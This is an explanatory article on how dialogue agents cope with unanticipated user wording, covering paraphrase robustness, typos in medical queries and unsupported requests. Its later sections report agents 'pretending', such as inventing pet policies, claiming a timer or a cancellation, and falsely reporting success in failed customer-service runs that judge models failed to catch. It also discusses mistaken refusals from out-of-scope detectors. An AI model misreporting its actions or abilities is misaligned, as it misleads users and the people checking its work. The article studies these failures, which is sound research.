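# How open-ended dialogue agents cope with language their developers did not anticipate

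## What makes users' language unconstrained, and why is that a problem?

An open-ended dialogue agent is a program that converses with people in ordinary language and accepts any input, unlike older software that offered a menu or a fixed list of commands. Examples include Siri, Alexa, ChatGPT and companion chatbots. Some of these agents are information management applications, which find, store, organise or act on a user's information by answering questions, setting reminders, sending messages and making bookings. Others are entertainment applications for social chat, games and role-play. In both cases, the developer decides what the agent can do but can't control what people say to it. Users' language is unconstrained because they choose their own words, topic, order and level of detail.

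Take a person who wants a reminder to ring their mother at six this evening. They might type or say any of these:

- "Set a reminder for 6 p.m. today: call Mum."
- "Don't let me forget to ring my mother at six."
- "remnd me cal mum 6"
- "Remind me to call Mum."
- "Remind me to call Mum at six. Actually no, she has choir, make it half past seven."
- "Remind me to call Mum as soon as she's off the phone to my sister."
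- "Mum's always in by six and I always forget."

Or the same person may open the same app and say "I haven't spoken to my mum in weeks, can we just talk for a bit?", which isn't a request for a reminder at all.

The most obvious variation is in wording. "Don't let me forget to ring my mother at six" makes the same request as the plain command without sharing a single word with it. A hint goes further and leaves the request unsaid. In *How To Do Things With Prompts*, Šekrst and Karlić (2026) sorted 2,000 messages sent to ChatGPT, and they illustrate the steps in between with a request to translate a song. The user can give an order ("Translate the song"), state a need ("I need this song translated"), type a fragment ("translate song"), or just paste in the lyrics with no instruction.

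Typed messages contain misspellings like "remnd", and speech can be misrecognised, so that "call Mum" reaches the software as "call Tom". People also seem to take less care when they know they are writing to a machine. *Mind the Gap* (2025) reports that messages to human agents scored 14.5% higher on politeness and formality, and 5.3% higher on grammar, than messages to language-model assistants. An agent trained on tidy conversations between people may therefore be poorly prepared for the way users write to it.

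A request is underspecified if it leaves out a detail the agent needs to carry it out correctly. "Remind me to call Mum", for example, leaves out the time. Even "at six" is ambiguous, since it could mean morning or evening. Long requests can also be underspecified. According to *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026), roughly one in six requests for advice is long but poor in information, with a lot of context around a vague question.

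People also change their minds mid-conversation, and they don't always say so. Jurafsky and Martin (2021), in *Chatbots & Dialogue Systems*, reproduce a phone call in which a traveller agrees to fly home on the 15th, asks what day of the week that is, and then says they would consider staying until Sunday. The human travel agent has to infer that the booking has changed. The request for a reminder when the mother finishes another call poses a different problem. Its wording is clear, but an ordinary reminder app can't tell when she hangs up, so this is an unsupported request.

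### The vocabulary problem and habitability

People often choose different words for the same thing. In *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication*, Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1987) studied the words people spontaneously choose for things in five areas of computer use. In every area, the probability that two people favoured the same word for the same thing was below 0.20.

That number also applies to command names, where the two people are in effect the designer and the user. If the designer gives each function the one name that seems best to them, the user's first guess matches it less than a fifth of the time. In simulations by Furnas and colleagues, this approach failed 80 to 90% of the time in many common situations. Their remedy was "unlimited aliasing", which means accepting every word that people actually use for a thing, and it improved success several-fold.

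Collecting those words takes work. Good, Whiteside and colleagues did it for an email program. A hidden operator stepped in whenever the software failed to recognise what someone typed, and the researchers then revised the software to accept the new commands. The first version recognised 7% of the commands that 67 people came up with, and the final version recognised 76%. The software might well have done worse with new users, because these same people's commands had shaped it. About one command in four still failed, even though the program handled only email.

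These designers wanted what is more broadly called habitability, the ease with which users stay within the language a system accepts. Hone and Baber (2001), in *Designing habitable dialogues for speech-based interaction with computers*, trace the term to a 1968 paper by Watt. In Watt's scheme, a minimally habitable system accepts one sentence for each meaning a user might want to express, and a fully habitable one accepts every paraphrase. Watt thought real systems could only approximate full habitability because the number of possible paraphrases is so large.

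Hone and Baber describe five levels at which a system can restrict its users, and the reminder can break the limits at each. The system can limit meaning (it offers reminders but can't tell when the mother is free) and what counts as an answer at a given point in the dialogue (it asks "What time?" and the user says "after my meeting"). It can also limit word order and vocabulary, so that "call" works and "ring" doesn't. Finally, it can limit how the words must sound, so an accent or a noisy kitchen can cause problems. Loosening the limits at one level can tighten them at another. For instance, a spoken system that accepts "oh" and "nought" as well as "zero" has more similar-sounding words to confuse.

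Moore (2016) argues in *Is Spoken Language All-or-Nothing?* that improving a dialogue system may not always make it easier to use. In his account, usability rises with flexibility at first, then collapses when users no longer know what they can say. People can see the limits of a rigid menu and hardly need to think about limits when talking to a person, but a system in between can sound as though it will accept anything, which leads users to make requests it can't handle. Moore calls this dip in usability the habitability gap, and he advises matching the whole system to its weakest part, even if that means giving a robot a robotic voice.

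This idea deserves stronger evidence than Moore gives. His curve is a schematic drawing borrowed from a 2006 talk. He also cites a survey in which 13% of respondents used an assistant like Siri every day, while 46% had tried one once and given up. But the main reasons people gave were inaccuracy and a lack of privacy, neither of which is quite the same as not knowing what to say. Moore also doubted that anyone could build a general-purpose voice agent, which looks too pessimistic given the range of things people now do with chatbots.

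His narrower point, that users can't see a system's limits because a conversation displays no menu, has held up better. *Revisiting Habitability in Conversational Systems* (Kocaballi, Coiera and Berkovsky, 2020) distinguishes between what the system can do and what language its interface accepts, neither of which users can see. Users can't reliably find out either one by asking the agent. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes users who asked a chatbot whether it could run code or make pictures, and cases in which the model wrongly answered that it had an ability.

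### Sorting a request into intent and slots

How an agent fails depends a good deal on how it works. The older of the two main designs represents every request as an intent (the action the user wants) and a set of slots (the details that action needs). In Jurafsky and Martin's description, a speech recogniser first turns any spoken request into text. The system then decides which domain the request belongs to, such as alarms or flights, picks one intent within that domain, and extracts the words that fill its slots. From "Wake me tomorrow at 6" it should get the alarm-clock domain, the intent to set an alarm, and a time of six o'clock the next day.

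A component called the dialogue state tracker combines these slots with what the user said earlier in the conversation. The dialogue policy then decides whether to ask for a missing slot, confirm a doubtful one, or act. The reply usually comes from a template that the developer wrote in advance.

The simplest way to spot an intent is with a hand-written pattern. Jurafsky and Martin's example for setting an alarm matches only "wake me", "wake me up", "set an alarm", "set the alarm" and "get me up". Many later systems instead use a classifier, which learns from sentences that people have labelled with the right intent and slots. As of 2021, most commercial systems were still hybrids built on this basic design.

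The seven reminders show the strengths and limits of a slot-based system. "Remind me to call Mum" is easy to handle because the time slot is visibly empty and the policy can ask for the time. A hand-written pattern will miss "Don't let me forget" unless somebody thought of the phrase, while a classifier may recognise it if its training sentences were similar enough. When the user changes the time because the mother has choir, the message contains two times for one slot, and the system has to work out which one to discard.

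Spoken corrections are even harder to handle. In one early system that Jurafsky and Martin cite, the speech recogniser got words wrong twice as often in corrections as in other utterances, partly because people exaggerate their pronunciation when they repeat themselves ("I said BAL-TI-MORE, not Boston").

The system has no slot for "as soon as she's off the phone to my sister", so it will probably ask for a time or drop the condition. The hint is harder to handle because it mentions Mum and six o'clock but contains no request for a classifier to label. The system isn't designed for the person who wants to talk, so it replies with some form of "Sorry, I didn't catch that". That reply is annoying, but at least the user knows straight away that nothing has happened.

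### Giving the whole conversation to a language model

The newer design has no list of intents. It uses a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. The developer writes some general instructions and a description of each tool (a function the agent can call, such as one that creates a reminder from a text and a time). The software sends these to the model with the whole conversation so far. The model then generates either a reply to the user or a tool call, here a call to the reminder function with "call Mum" and 18:00 filled in. Ordinary code runs the call and adds the result to the conversation, and then the model runs again. This repeats until the model produces a reply.

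Under this arrangement, developers don't have to anticipate "don't let me forget". The model can usually handle the misspelt request too, it can use the change of mind, which is in the text, and it can converse with the lonely user. The vocabulary problem in its 1987 form, where the system rejects a request because the user chose the wrong word, has largely gone.

But the design doesn't require the model to call a tool. If a user says "Mum's always in by six and I always forget", the model can reply with a sympathetic remark about busy evenings and set no reminder. In *Lost in the Request*, Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of failure by rewriting requests as hints while keeping the desired outcome the same. On one benchmark of conversations with a tool-using assistant, the success rate fell by 22.4 points from 52.7%. The agents mostly left out actions they should have taken,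 and did not take significantly more wrong ones. Such an omission is easy to miss when the reply reads well, so the user may not notice until after the time they meant to call.

The other reminders carry similar risks. A program can check whether a reminder's time slot is empty, whereas a language model may supply a plausible time and continue. Details that arrive over several turns cause other failures. When a request is unsupported, the agent can generate "I'll remind you when she's free" as easily as a refusal, so it may pretend to have done something it has no means to do.

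In *What It Wants Me To Say*, Liu, Sarkar and colleagues (2023) compare the many ways of asking for a two-minute timer with the few that voice assistants typically got right. Language models accept a far wider range of wordings, they argue, but this makes the effective ones harder to learn. An older system would reject a bad phrasing outright, whereas a language model will interpret it somehow, and the user can't easily tell why the result came out as it did or what to say differently next time. The models they wrote about are now several generations old, but *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?* (2026) reaches much the same view about programming in plain English, which may spare people from learning a programming language but require them to learn which English gives good results.

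### What people say to current chatbots

Users seem to be getting less explicit. Šekrst and Karlić compared equal numbers of messages from 2023 and 2025, and found that the balance between naming the action wanted and only implying it shifted by 14.9 percentage points towards implying it. They think people have come to trust the system to fill in the rest. The 2025 sample has more messages from the middle of a conversation, where people naturally leave things out (583 per thousand, against 538 in 2023), but that could explain at most about 4.5 points of the shift. A bigger reservation is that the messages come from conversations people chose to share publicly, and probably from different people in each year. If the trend is real, better agents lead users to write messages that are harder to interpret, and developers can't rely on users to make their requests explicit.

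*Taxonomy of User Needs and Actions* (Shelby, Diaz and Prabhakaran, 2025) is the fullest catalogue of what people ask for. They built their categories by reading 899 conversations from two public collections of chatbot logs, then tried them on another 294. The taxonomy groups 57 types of request into 14 strategies and six broad modes. Four modes cover the work that developers would expect: finding information, processing it, getting guidance or having a task done, and creating or changing content. The fifth is social and includes jokes, thanks and repairs such as "No, I meant the book, not the movie." The sixth is talk about the conversation itself, as when a user assigns the agent a role ("You are a pirate") or sets a rule that "Y" means "yes".

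The taxonomy even includes keyboard mashing, abandoned sentences, and people talking to themselves. In one conversation, the user says hello, turns down an offer of help, asks "can we just chat?", and then goes on for 41 turns. When Shelby and colleagues labelled the purpose of each of the 294 test conversations, they marked 17 as "unknown".

All 1,247 user messages in the test set fitted an existing category. This is a little less impressive because the taxonomy includes an "uninterpretable" category, which can hold nearly anything. The logs are also text, and the test conversations date from 2023 and 2024, so the taxonomy can't show how people speak to a kitchen speaker or to an agent with access to their calendar. It is more useful for showing how little the form of a message reveals about its purpose. For example, "Mum's always in by six and I always forget" looks exactly like what the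 taxonomy calls background information, which people give about their lives as context, but it may also be a request, depending on what the speaker wants.

### What counts as robust

Robustness is how little an agent's success falls when users speak in ways its developers did not plan for. Chen and colleagues define this precisely for wording. They compare results when only the phrasing of a request changes, while the information or action the user wants, the names, numbers, dates and correct outcome stay the same. A perfectly robust agent would set the same reminder whether the user gave a plain command, misspelt it or only hinted at it. An agent that never set reminders would also show no drop in success, so the drop means little without the starting level of success.

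For the other kinds of variation, success can't mean producing the same result every time. An agent that receives no time for the reminder succeeds by asking for one, and an agent that can't tell when the mother is off the phone succeeds by saying so. This discussion concerns ordinary users, who want the agent to work, rather than attackers, who choose their words to make it break its rules. Shelby and colleagues point out, however, that a message doesn't always reveal which of the two sent it.

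## How much does the wording of a single request change the result?

Researchers test robustness to wording alone by running an agent on several paraphrases of each request and comparing the results. The size of the measured effect depends a good deal on the method of comparison.

### Average success, worst-case success and consistency

Suppose a developer takes 100 requests and writes each one in five ways. Average success is the share of all 500 messages that the agent handles correctly. Worst-case success is the share of the 100 requests that it handles correctly in all five wordings. Consistency is the share of requests for which the five results agree, either all right or all wrong. Like a drop in success, consistency means little on its own, because an agent that gets every message wrong is perfectly consistent.

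Suppose an agent handles 90% of wordings. If its errors are independent, so that failing on one wording of a request doesn't make failing on another more likely, it will handle all five wordings only 59% of the time (0.9 to the fifth power). About two requests in five will then fail in at least one ordinary wording.

Errors may not be independent, though. If the agent fails on every wording of ten hard requests and on nothing else, its average and worst-case success are both 90%, and its consistency is 100%. If the 50 failures are spread across 50 different requests, the average is still 90%, but worst-case success drops to 50%.

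An agent's average success rate is the chance that it will handle a randomly chosen message correctly, but people don't choose their wording at random. If an agent averages 90% but fails on "don't let me forget", someone who always uses that phrase will get a failure every time.

### Stable averages, unstable answers

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, measured all this on 13 language models with factual questions and maths problems. A model wrote the paraphrases, and two automatic checks discarded any that changed the meaning. When people reviewed about 1,250 of the pairs, they agreed with the checks at least 92% of the time. These are some of the results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt a model to repeat popular misconceptions:

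| Model | Average success | Right in every wording | Right in at least one wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 51.0% | 29.8% | 69.0% |
| GPT-4o | 55.8% | 40.2% | 72.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.7% | 58.5% | 85.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 61.3% | 44.1% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3 32B with reasoning | 80.3% | 69.8% | 87.6% |

GPT-4.1 got 27% of the questions right in some wordings but not in others. Its worst-case success, the share of questions it got right in every wording, was 15 points below its average. Its errors weren't independent across wordings, because some questions were hard for it however they were phrased. If the errors had been independent, two wordings per question would have lowered worst-case success to 54%, and each further wording would have lowered it more.

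Rewording changes results on individual questions more than the average shows, because gains and losses mostly cancel. Faghih and colleagues compared each model's result on the original question with its most common result across all the wordings. GPT-4.1 went from right to wrong on about 4.4% of the questions and from wrong to right on about 3.2%, a net loss of just over one percentage point. The gains also count against the explanation that models have simply memorised the published wording of well-known test questions. Memorisation would explain the losses, but not why a model gets a question right only after someone rephrases it.

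Letting a model reason at length before answering seems to reduce the effect of wording. For Qwen3 32B, it narrowed the gap between "at least one" and "every" wording from 31 points to 18, although the reasoning runs covered fewer questions (275 rather than 388).

The same pattern appears in pathology. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four models that answer questions about pathology slides. Paraphrasing the questions had no detectable effect on accuracy, but it changed between 8% and 23% of the answers. A hospital that looked only at accuracy would miss that a doctor who rephrased a question about a slide might get a different answer.

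*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reports more stability. It tested four models on 262 dilemmas, such as one with a painting and a dog both out in the rain. Paraphrasing the dilemmas did not reliably shift how often the models chose each side. This suggests that the models' general leanings are stable, but individual choices can still switch in both directions without changing the overall rate, as GPT-4.1's did.

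### How much of the effect comes from rigid scoring?

Some researchers think that much of this sensitivity is measurement error. For example, a test script might accept only the answer "18:00". If one wording of the request leads the model to write "18:00" and another leads it to write "six in the evening", the script marks the second answer wrong. The model then appears to be sensitive to wording when only its style of reply has changed.

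In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models questions from six benchmarks under 12 different sets of instructions. They scored the answers with traditional automatic rules and also with a second language model, which judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. The most extreme case was Gemma 2, a small open model, on school science questions. Under the traditional rules, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the instructions, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With a model as judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The ranking of the seven models also changed much less between sets of instructions when a model judged the answers.

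On maths problems, where the traditional scoring rules already recognised equivalent expressions, they gave results about as stable as the judge's. This suggests that bad rules caused the instability, and that any scoring method will do if it recognises a correct answer in an unexpected form.

Hua and colleagues conclude that sensitivity is largely an artefact of evaluation. They make a strong case for average success, but their own human check is less reassuring about individual questions. People marked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 sets of instructions, and the verdict was the same every time for 73% of the questions. For the other 27%, whether the model was right seemed to depend on the instructions. That share was 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

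Some of that remainder is probably noise too, because marking errors compound as an agent's errors do. If one mark in 100 were wrong at random, about 11% of questions would look inconsistent across 12 answers even if the model had answered consistently. Chance variation in the model's answers adds more noise. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran agents five times on each task with identical wording and settings meant to minimise randomness, yet the agents often succeeded on one run and failed on another. Testers who reword a request without also repeating the original will mistake some of this variation for an effect of the wording.

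The two main studies also varied different things. Hua and colleagues changed the instructions around a question, which are mostly up to the developer, while Faghih and colleagues changed the question itself, which is closer to what users do. The Faghih study also used model judges and accepted a verdict only when at least three out of four agreed, so rigid scoring can't explain much of its result.

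Swings of tens of points in average success, then, mostly reflect bad scoring. Rewording a request still changes average success by a few points, and models of that generation are inconsistent on perhaps a fifth or a quarter of questions. Plain paraphrase is also a mild test. It changed average success by at most 7.3 points in Faghih and colleagues' study, about a third of the drop that Chen and colleagues saw when they turned requests into hints.

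### Network operators' requests

Question-answering tests don't show what happens when an agent has to act. Ahmed, Abbas and Choudhury (2026), in *How Far Can Lightweight LLMs Go in Intent-to-SLO Translation?*, studied requests from network operators about where a piece of software should run. A typical request is for a machine with at least 2 GB of memory and the highest storage capacity. A language model has to turn the request into a list of exact requirements, which other software then enforces. If the request is ambiguous, contradictory, garbled or unsupported, the model should return an empty list.

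The researchers took 716 requests, 195 of them invalid, and used a language model to reword each one in three ways, for a total of 2,148 rewordings. The first adds chat around the request, with a remark about old machines being retired and a thank-you at the end. The second rephrases and reorders the request and adds a sentence of background. The third turns it into a hurried list with typos, such as "pick the node what have the highest storge capacity". Automatic tests confirmed that the rewordings kept the numbers, units and names. A human reviewer checked the rewordings of 100 requests and agreed in 95% of cases that they also kept the meaning.

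They then ran the rewordings on four small open models, two from the Qwen3.5 family and two from Gemma 4. They tested each model with four versions of the prompt, with or without worked examples and with or without an instruction to reason step by step, for a total of 16 configurations. Rewording lowered the rejection rate for invalid requests in 15 of them, by up to 18.8 points (from about 80% to about 61%). In the remaining configuration, the model had rejected only 1.5% of invalid requests before rewording, so the rate had little room to fall.

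Valid requests suffered less. The score for translating them fell in 14 configurations, by up to 9.4 points.

Including examples in the prompt reduced the drop in rejection scores. With neither examples nor step-by-step reasoning, the models' rejection scores fell by 8.7 to 18.8 points. With three short examples, one of them a contradictory request, rejection scores fell by 4.4 to 11.4 points for three of the four models, and their scores on valid requests fell by at most 2.5 points.

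The kind of rewording also mattered. The models accepted broken fragments more often when friendly sentences surrounded them, because the fragments then read like normal requests. Reordering a request or turning it into a list hid contradictions, so the models accepted more requests for two incompatible things. If a user chats a little or types in a hurry, the agent is therefore more likely to act on a request it should have questioned.

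All four models have fewer than ten billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the best systems are far larger. The field is technical, every request has one exact answer, and a model wrote the rewordings as instructed. The added sentences also mean that the test didn't measure the effect of paraphrase alone. A leading chatbot that sets reminders may not show losses of the same size, though nothing about the mechanism is specific to computer networks.

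### Typos and informal style

Patients' messages to doctors are less polished than exam questions. In the best-known experiment on this, *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered pat
 messages and asked four models what the patient should do: GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3, and Palmyra-Med, a medical model. The messages came from 61 synthetic cancer cases and 147 posts to a medical forum on Reddit.

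The alterations included typos, extra spaces, all lower case, hesitant wording ("maybe", "sort of") and what the researchers called colourful wording ("wow", "really"). They also swapped or removed the patient's gender. None of this should have affected the advice on whether the patient should manage at home, see a clinician, or get a test or other medical resource.

The researchers also allowed for chance. They resampled answers to the unaltered messages and counted only the changes beyond those that resampling alone produced. These are the results on whether the patient should manage at home, in percentage points:

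| Change to the message | Extra answers that changed | Extra wrong advice to manage at home |
|---|---|---|
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Hesitant wording | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Colourful wording | 12.9 | 5.9 |

Typos changed a fair number of answers but added relatively little dangerous advice. An expressive style changed more answers and added more dangerous advice. Overall accuracy on these messages barely changed, so here too the problem wasn't visible in the average.

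The university's own MIT News article, *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*, overstates the increase in advice to self-manage, giving it as 7 to 9 percent. In the paper, 7 to 9 percent is roughly the share of answers that changed in either direction, and switches towards managing at home rose by 4.6 points on average.

After most of the alterations, the models wrongly told more women than men that they didn't need to see a clinician. Extra spaces alone led to about 7% more errors for female patients. When the question was whether to manage a condition at home, the answers for men often changed more, but women were still more likely to be wrongly advised to stay home. The gap persisted when the researchers removed every mention of gender and grouped patients by the gender that the model guessed, so a patient's writing style may be enough to cause it.

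A second experiment tested diagnosis on about 1,300 cases, some presented as conversations, and accuracy fell by around 7 points when the cases were altered. This result is harder to interpret because the fall was similar for every alteration, between 5 and 9 points, including typos, capital letters and a swapped gender. The models may have been fragile in general, or something else about the altered runs may have lowered their scores.

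*The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared human readers with models by giving 800 original and altered cases to 36 medical students and to four models much like the earlier ones. It reports that changes of gender and style affected the models' decisions more than the students'. The students may well have been steadier, but this comparison doesn't establish it, because its measure of stability is mutual information, which captures how well the answer to the original message predicts the answer to the altered one. An adviser who said "no" to everybody would score zero despite never changing an answer, and the models almost always said "no" to managing at home.

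### Dialect, second-language English and misheard speech

The typos and extra spaces in the MIT experiments were also meant to represent patients with limited English. They do this poorly, because someone writing in a second language may pick an unusual verb, leave out an article or carry over the word order of their first language, and random misspellings reproduce none of this. The results therefore don't show how much worse the models perform for second-language speakers. Gourabathina and colleagues plan to use more natural messages in future work.

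An agent may misunderstand a message written in dialect, or understand it but treat its author differently. *From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight* (2025) notes that language models cope with slang and typos better than earlier software did, but can still misread unusual slang and rare dialect phrases. Gourabathina and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models associated African American English with racial stereotypes. A test that checks only whether the agent understood the request would miss unequal treatment.

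A model that handles typos well may still handle speech recognition errors badly. A typo is visible in the text, and a language model can usually repair it. A speech recogniser outputs real words, so when "call Mum" comes out as "call Tom", the model receives a wrong request that looks normal. It can recover only if other information reveals the error, for example if the user has no contact called Tom. These errors mostly affect people whose accents the recogniser handles badly, and a better language model can only partly make up for that.

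### Have newer models improved?

Five years ago, an ordinary figure of speech could make a dialogue model reply badly. In *Investigating Robustness of Dialog Models to Popular Figurative Language Constructs*, Jhamtani, Gangal and colleagues (2021) collected everyday conversations that contained idioms, metaphors and other figures of speech. People rated the replies of five dialogue models 10% to 23% lower on these than on the full set of conversations. When a speaker talked of making an admirer "face the music", for example, GPT-2 replied "let's rock and roll". Only 2.2% of messages contained a figure of speech, but 13.1% of conversations had at least one, and a single misreading can spoil the replies that follow. Those models were tiny by current standards, so the numbers are out of date.

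Higher accuracy leaves less room for wording to matter. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), GPT-5 answered 1,037 law-school admission questions with no special prompt (98.8% correct), with instructions to act as an expert (98.6%), and with a fixed answer format (98.6%). Even if it missed different questions each time, it answered at least 96% correctly under all three conditions. The questions stayed the same, so the comparison tests the developer's instructions rather than the user's language.

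Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, found a similar relationship within a single model. They wrote 12,000 instructions in 11 versions each and had another model score the answers from 1 to 100. The higher an instruction's average score, the less its scores varied between versions. They call this a scaling law, which seems too strong a term, since scores that average close to 100 can't vary much. Some of their rewrites also deliberately added ambiguity, so the versions didn't all mean the same thing.

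In one of their examples, "validate function parameters" gives steadier results than "check the inputs", because "check" could mean several things to a programmer. The first wording contains more information. Some apparent sensitivity to wording is therefore a model's reasonable uncertainty about a vague request, which no improvement in the model would remove completely.

Rabanser and colleagues ran the broadest test of recent models, covering 15 from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used 26 customer-service tasks and 165 general-assistant tasks, with five paraphrases of each. To measure sensitivity to wording, they divided each model's success rate on the paraphrases by its success rate on the original wording. The newest models generally did modestly better than older ones, but sensitivity still varied widely among models. Most models handled tool failures and changes in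 data format well but had more trouble with rephrased tasks.

Because this measure compares averages, it can't detect gains and losses that cancel out, so the true inconsistency is probably greater than measured. The comparison also ends with models released in mid-2026, and it is still unclear whether later ones have closed the gap.

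## What happens when users ask for something the system cannot do?

Rewording a request only helps if the system can do what the user wants. For years, researchers had little idea how often dialogue systems failed to tell users that a request was unsupported, because the training and test conversations rarely contained such requests.

### Test users who already know the limits

Researchers collected many of these conversations using a method called Wizard of Oz, in which one person plays the user and another plays the system. MultiWOZ, one of the largest collections, has about 10,000 dialogues about hotels, restaurants and other services. Each person playing the user received a goal, such as finding a guesthouse in the north with free parking, booking it for three people and two nights from Wednesday, and getting the reference number.

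The system can handle every item in that goal, so a user following it will never ask for something unsupported, such as whether the guesthouse takes dogs. *Revealing User Familiarity Bias in Task-Oriented Dialogue via Interactive Evaluation* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2024) calls this user familiarity bias, because the people in the data behave as if they knew exactly what the system could do. Other ways of collecting dialogues have the same bias. For the Taskmaster-1 dataset, a single worker wrote both sides of each conversation, and other datasets came from simulated users that followed rules based on the system's functions.

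When a dialogue collection has few requests that the system cannot handle, both training and testing suffer. A model trained on these dialogues learns to say that no restaurant matches, but the dialogues contain few examples of an agent saying it has no information about dogs. The model then scores well on a test drawn from the same collection, because the test leaves out the same requests.

### Supported and unsupported goals compared

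To measure the effect, Kim and colleagues recruited 20 employees of a tech company and randomly split them into two groups of ten. Each person was to have five typed conversations with GALAXY, a dialogue model trained on MultiWOZ and at the time one of the best performers on it. The researchers lost one conversation to technical trouble, leaving 50 in the first group and 49 in the second.

The first group received hotel and restaurant goals from MultiWOZ. The second received parts of such goals, plus up to two requests that GALAXY couldn't meet. To find realistic requests, the researchers gave InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model, the start of a travel plan ("You are looking for a place to stay") and had it write the rest. It produced requests such as good reviews from past guests and meals included in the price. The researchers then selected by hand the requests that MultiWOZ doesn't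 cover. If GALAXY got something wrong, participants could repeat themselves up to twice.

Of the 50 conversations with supported goals, 24 ended without trouble. Of the 49 with some unsupported requests, only 4 did. The researchers also labelled the errors in GALAXY's replies, as a share of all turns:

| Error | Supported goals | Some unsupported requests |
|---|---|---|
| Pretending | 2.4% | 23.6% |
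| Irrelevant reply | 14.6% | 23.4% |
| Needless repetition | 4.8% | 6.6% |
| Self-contradiction | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Awkward or ungrammatical reply | 4.8% | 3.7% |
| Other | 2.9% | 2.7% |

The total rises by 32 points, 30 of which come from pretending and irrelevant replies. GALAXY was clumsy in both groups, but unsupported requests mostly brought out these two errors. Participants did no better in their later conversations than in their first, so five attempts were apparently not enough to learn what the system could do.

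The sample was only twenty young professionals, most of them with a postgraduate degree, and one researcher did most of the labelling. GALAXY, with about 109 million parameters, is tiny by current standards. The 23.6% also depends on how many unsupported requests the researchers put into the goals, so it doesn't measure how often real users make them. Still, the gap between 24 and 4 is too large to be explained by a few awkward participants, and the difference in how badly conversations ended remained after the researchers accounted for variation between individuals.

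### Why users rarely notice pretending

In one conversation, a participant asked whether the restaurant Wagamama was pet-friendly. GALAXY replied that it was and offered to book, and the participant asked for a table at seven that evening. The system had no information about pets. The user couldn't tell this from the reply and couldn't easily check the answer, since they were relying on the service for that information. If the answer was wrong, they would find out only when they arrived at the restaurant with their pet.

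A reply that repeats or contradicts itself looks wrong straight away, so the user can complain or give up. Participants' complaints to Kim and colleagues matched most of the error types in the labelled conversations, but nobody complained of pretending. Even the four conversations that ended without trouble may therefore have left someone with false information.

The researchers also checked whether a stronger language model would avoid these errors. They gave GPT-4-turbo a few of the conversations up to the point where GALAXY had made an error, and most of its replies were much better. For example, when a user asked about a guesthouse's cancellation policy, it replied that it didn't have that information. But it told the person with the dog that Wagamama does not allow pets, although neither it nor GALAXY had any information about that.

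A handful of examples can't establish a rate, and the set-up made it harder for GPT-4-turbo to answer honestly. It had to pick from GALAXY's list of actions, such as "inform", "recommend" and "offerbook", and the list had no option for admitting that it couldn't check. Kim and colleagues therefore put part of the blame on system design. They may also have missed a case. They present another reply, in which GPT-4-turbo said it had cancelled a reservation, as an example of fluency, but none of the actions in their sample prompt cancels anything.

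Automatic checks miss false claims too. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 recorded runs of customer-service agents on the tau2-bench benchmark. These agents generally had the tools for the tasks they failed, but they gave users the same false reassurance. Where only the agent could make changes, it claimed success in 45–48% of the runs that failed. Advani tested whether other language models could detect the false claims, and none scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They tended to be misled by confident closing messages.

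In the telecom part of the benchmark, where the customer also has to take actions, only 3% of failures included a false claim of success. Perhaps customers who can see that their phone still doesn't work say so before the agent declares the problem solved.

Pretending has also occurred in ChatGPT, which has a very large number of users. In April 2026, Gizmodo described a video in which ChatGPT's voice mode pretended to keep time for a user and then insisted that it had. The voice model had no timer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "a known issue" and thought a fix might take another year. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing GPT‑Live* that the voice mode ran on a model from the GPT-4o era, which OpenAI replaced in July.

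### Detecting an unsupported request

Older assistants use a classifier to match each request to one of a fixed list of intents, so developers have to add a way to reject requests that fit none of them. The simplest way is to set a confidence threshold. The classifier gives every intent a probability, and if the highest is below, say, 70%, the assistant replies that it can't help. Developers can also collect unsupported requests and train the classifier to recognise them as an extra intent, or train a separate classifier to filter them out first.

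Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, built a test, now known as CLINC150, for these methods. It has 22,500 requests covering 150 intents, plus 1,200 requests that fit none of them. BERT, the most accurate classifier they tried, sorted about 97% of supported requests correctly. After training on 100 unsupported requests, it caught only 40% of the remaining unsupported ones, and after training on 250 it caught 59%. With a confidence threshold instead, it caught 52%. The system that caught the most unsupported requests, 66%, sorted only 91% of supported requests correctly.

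Unsupported requests are hard to catch because they often look like supported ones. In the CLINC150 dataset, "send a text to mom saying i'm on my way" is supported but "create a contact labeled mom" is not. Unsupported requests also vary too much for a few hundred examples to cover. Collecting examples is difficult too, since only about 69% of the requests people wrote from prompts meant to produce unsupported ones were actually unsupported. *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding* (2026) still uses CLINC150.

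Catching more unsupported requests usually means refusing more supported ones. Suppose an assistant receives 1,000 requests, of which 100 are unsupported. A detector that catches 80% of those lets 20 through. If it also wrongly refuses 5% of the other 900, that adds 45 mistaken refusals, which is 36% of the 125 it makes. A stricter threshold might catch 90 of the 100 unsupported requests but refuse 15% of the rest. That would mean 10 fewer wrong results and 90 more mistaken refusals.

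The balance also depends on how common unsupported requests are. If only 20 of the 1,000 requests were unsupported, the original detector would catch 16 of them and refuse 49 supported requests, so about three in four refusals would be mistakes. Developers who choose a threshold using dialogues with familiar users may badly misjudge this proportion.

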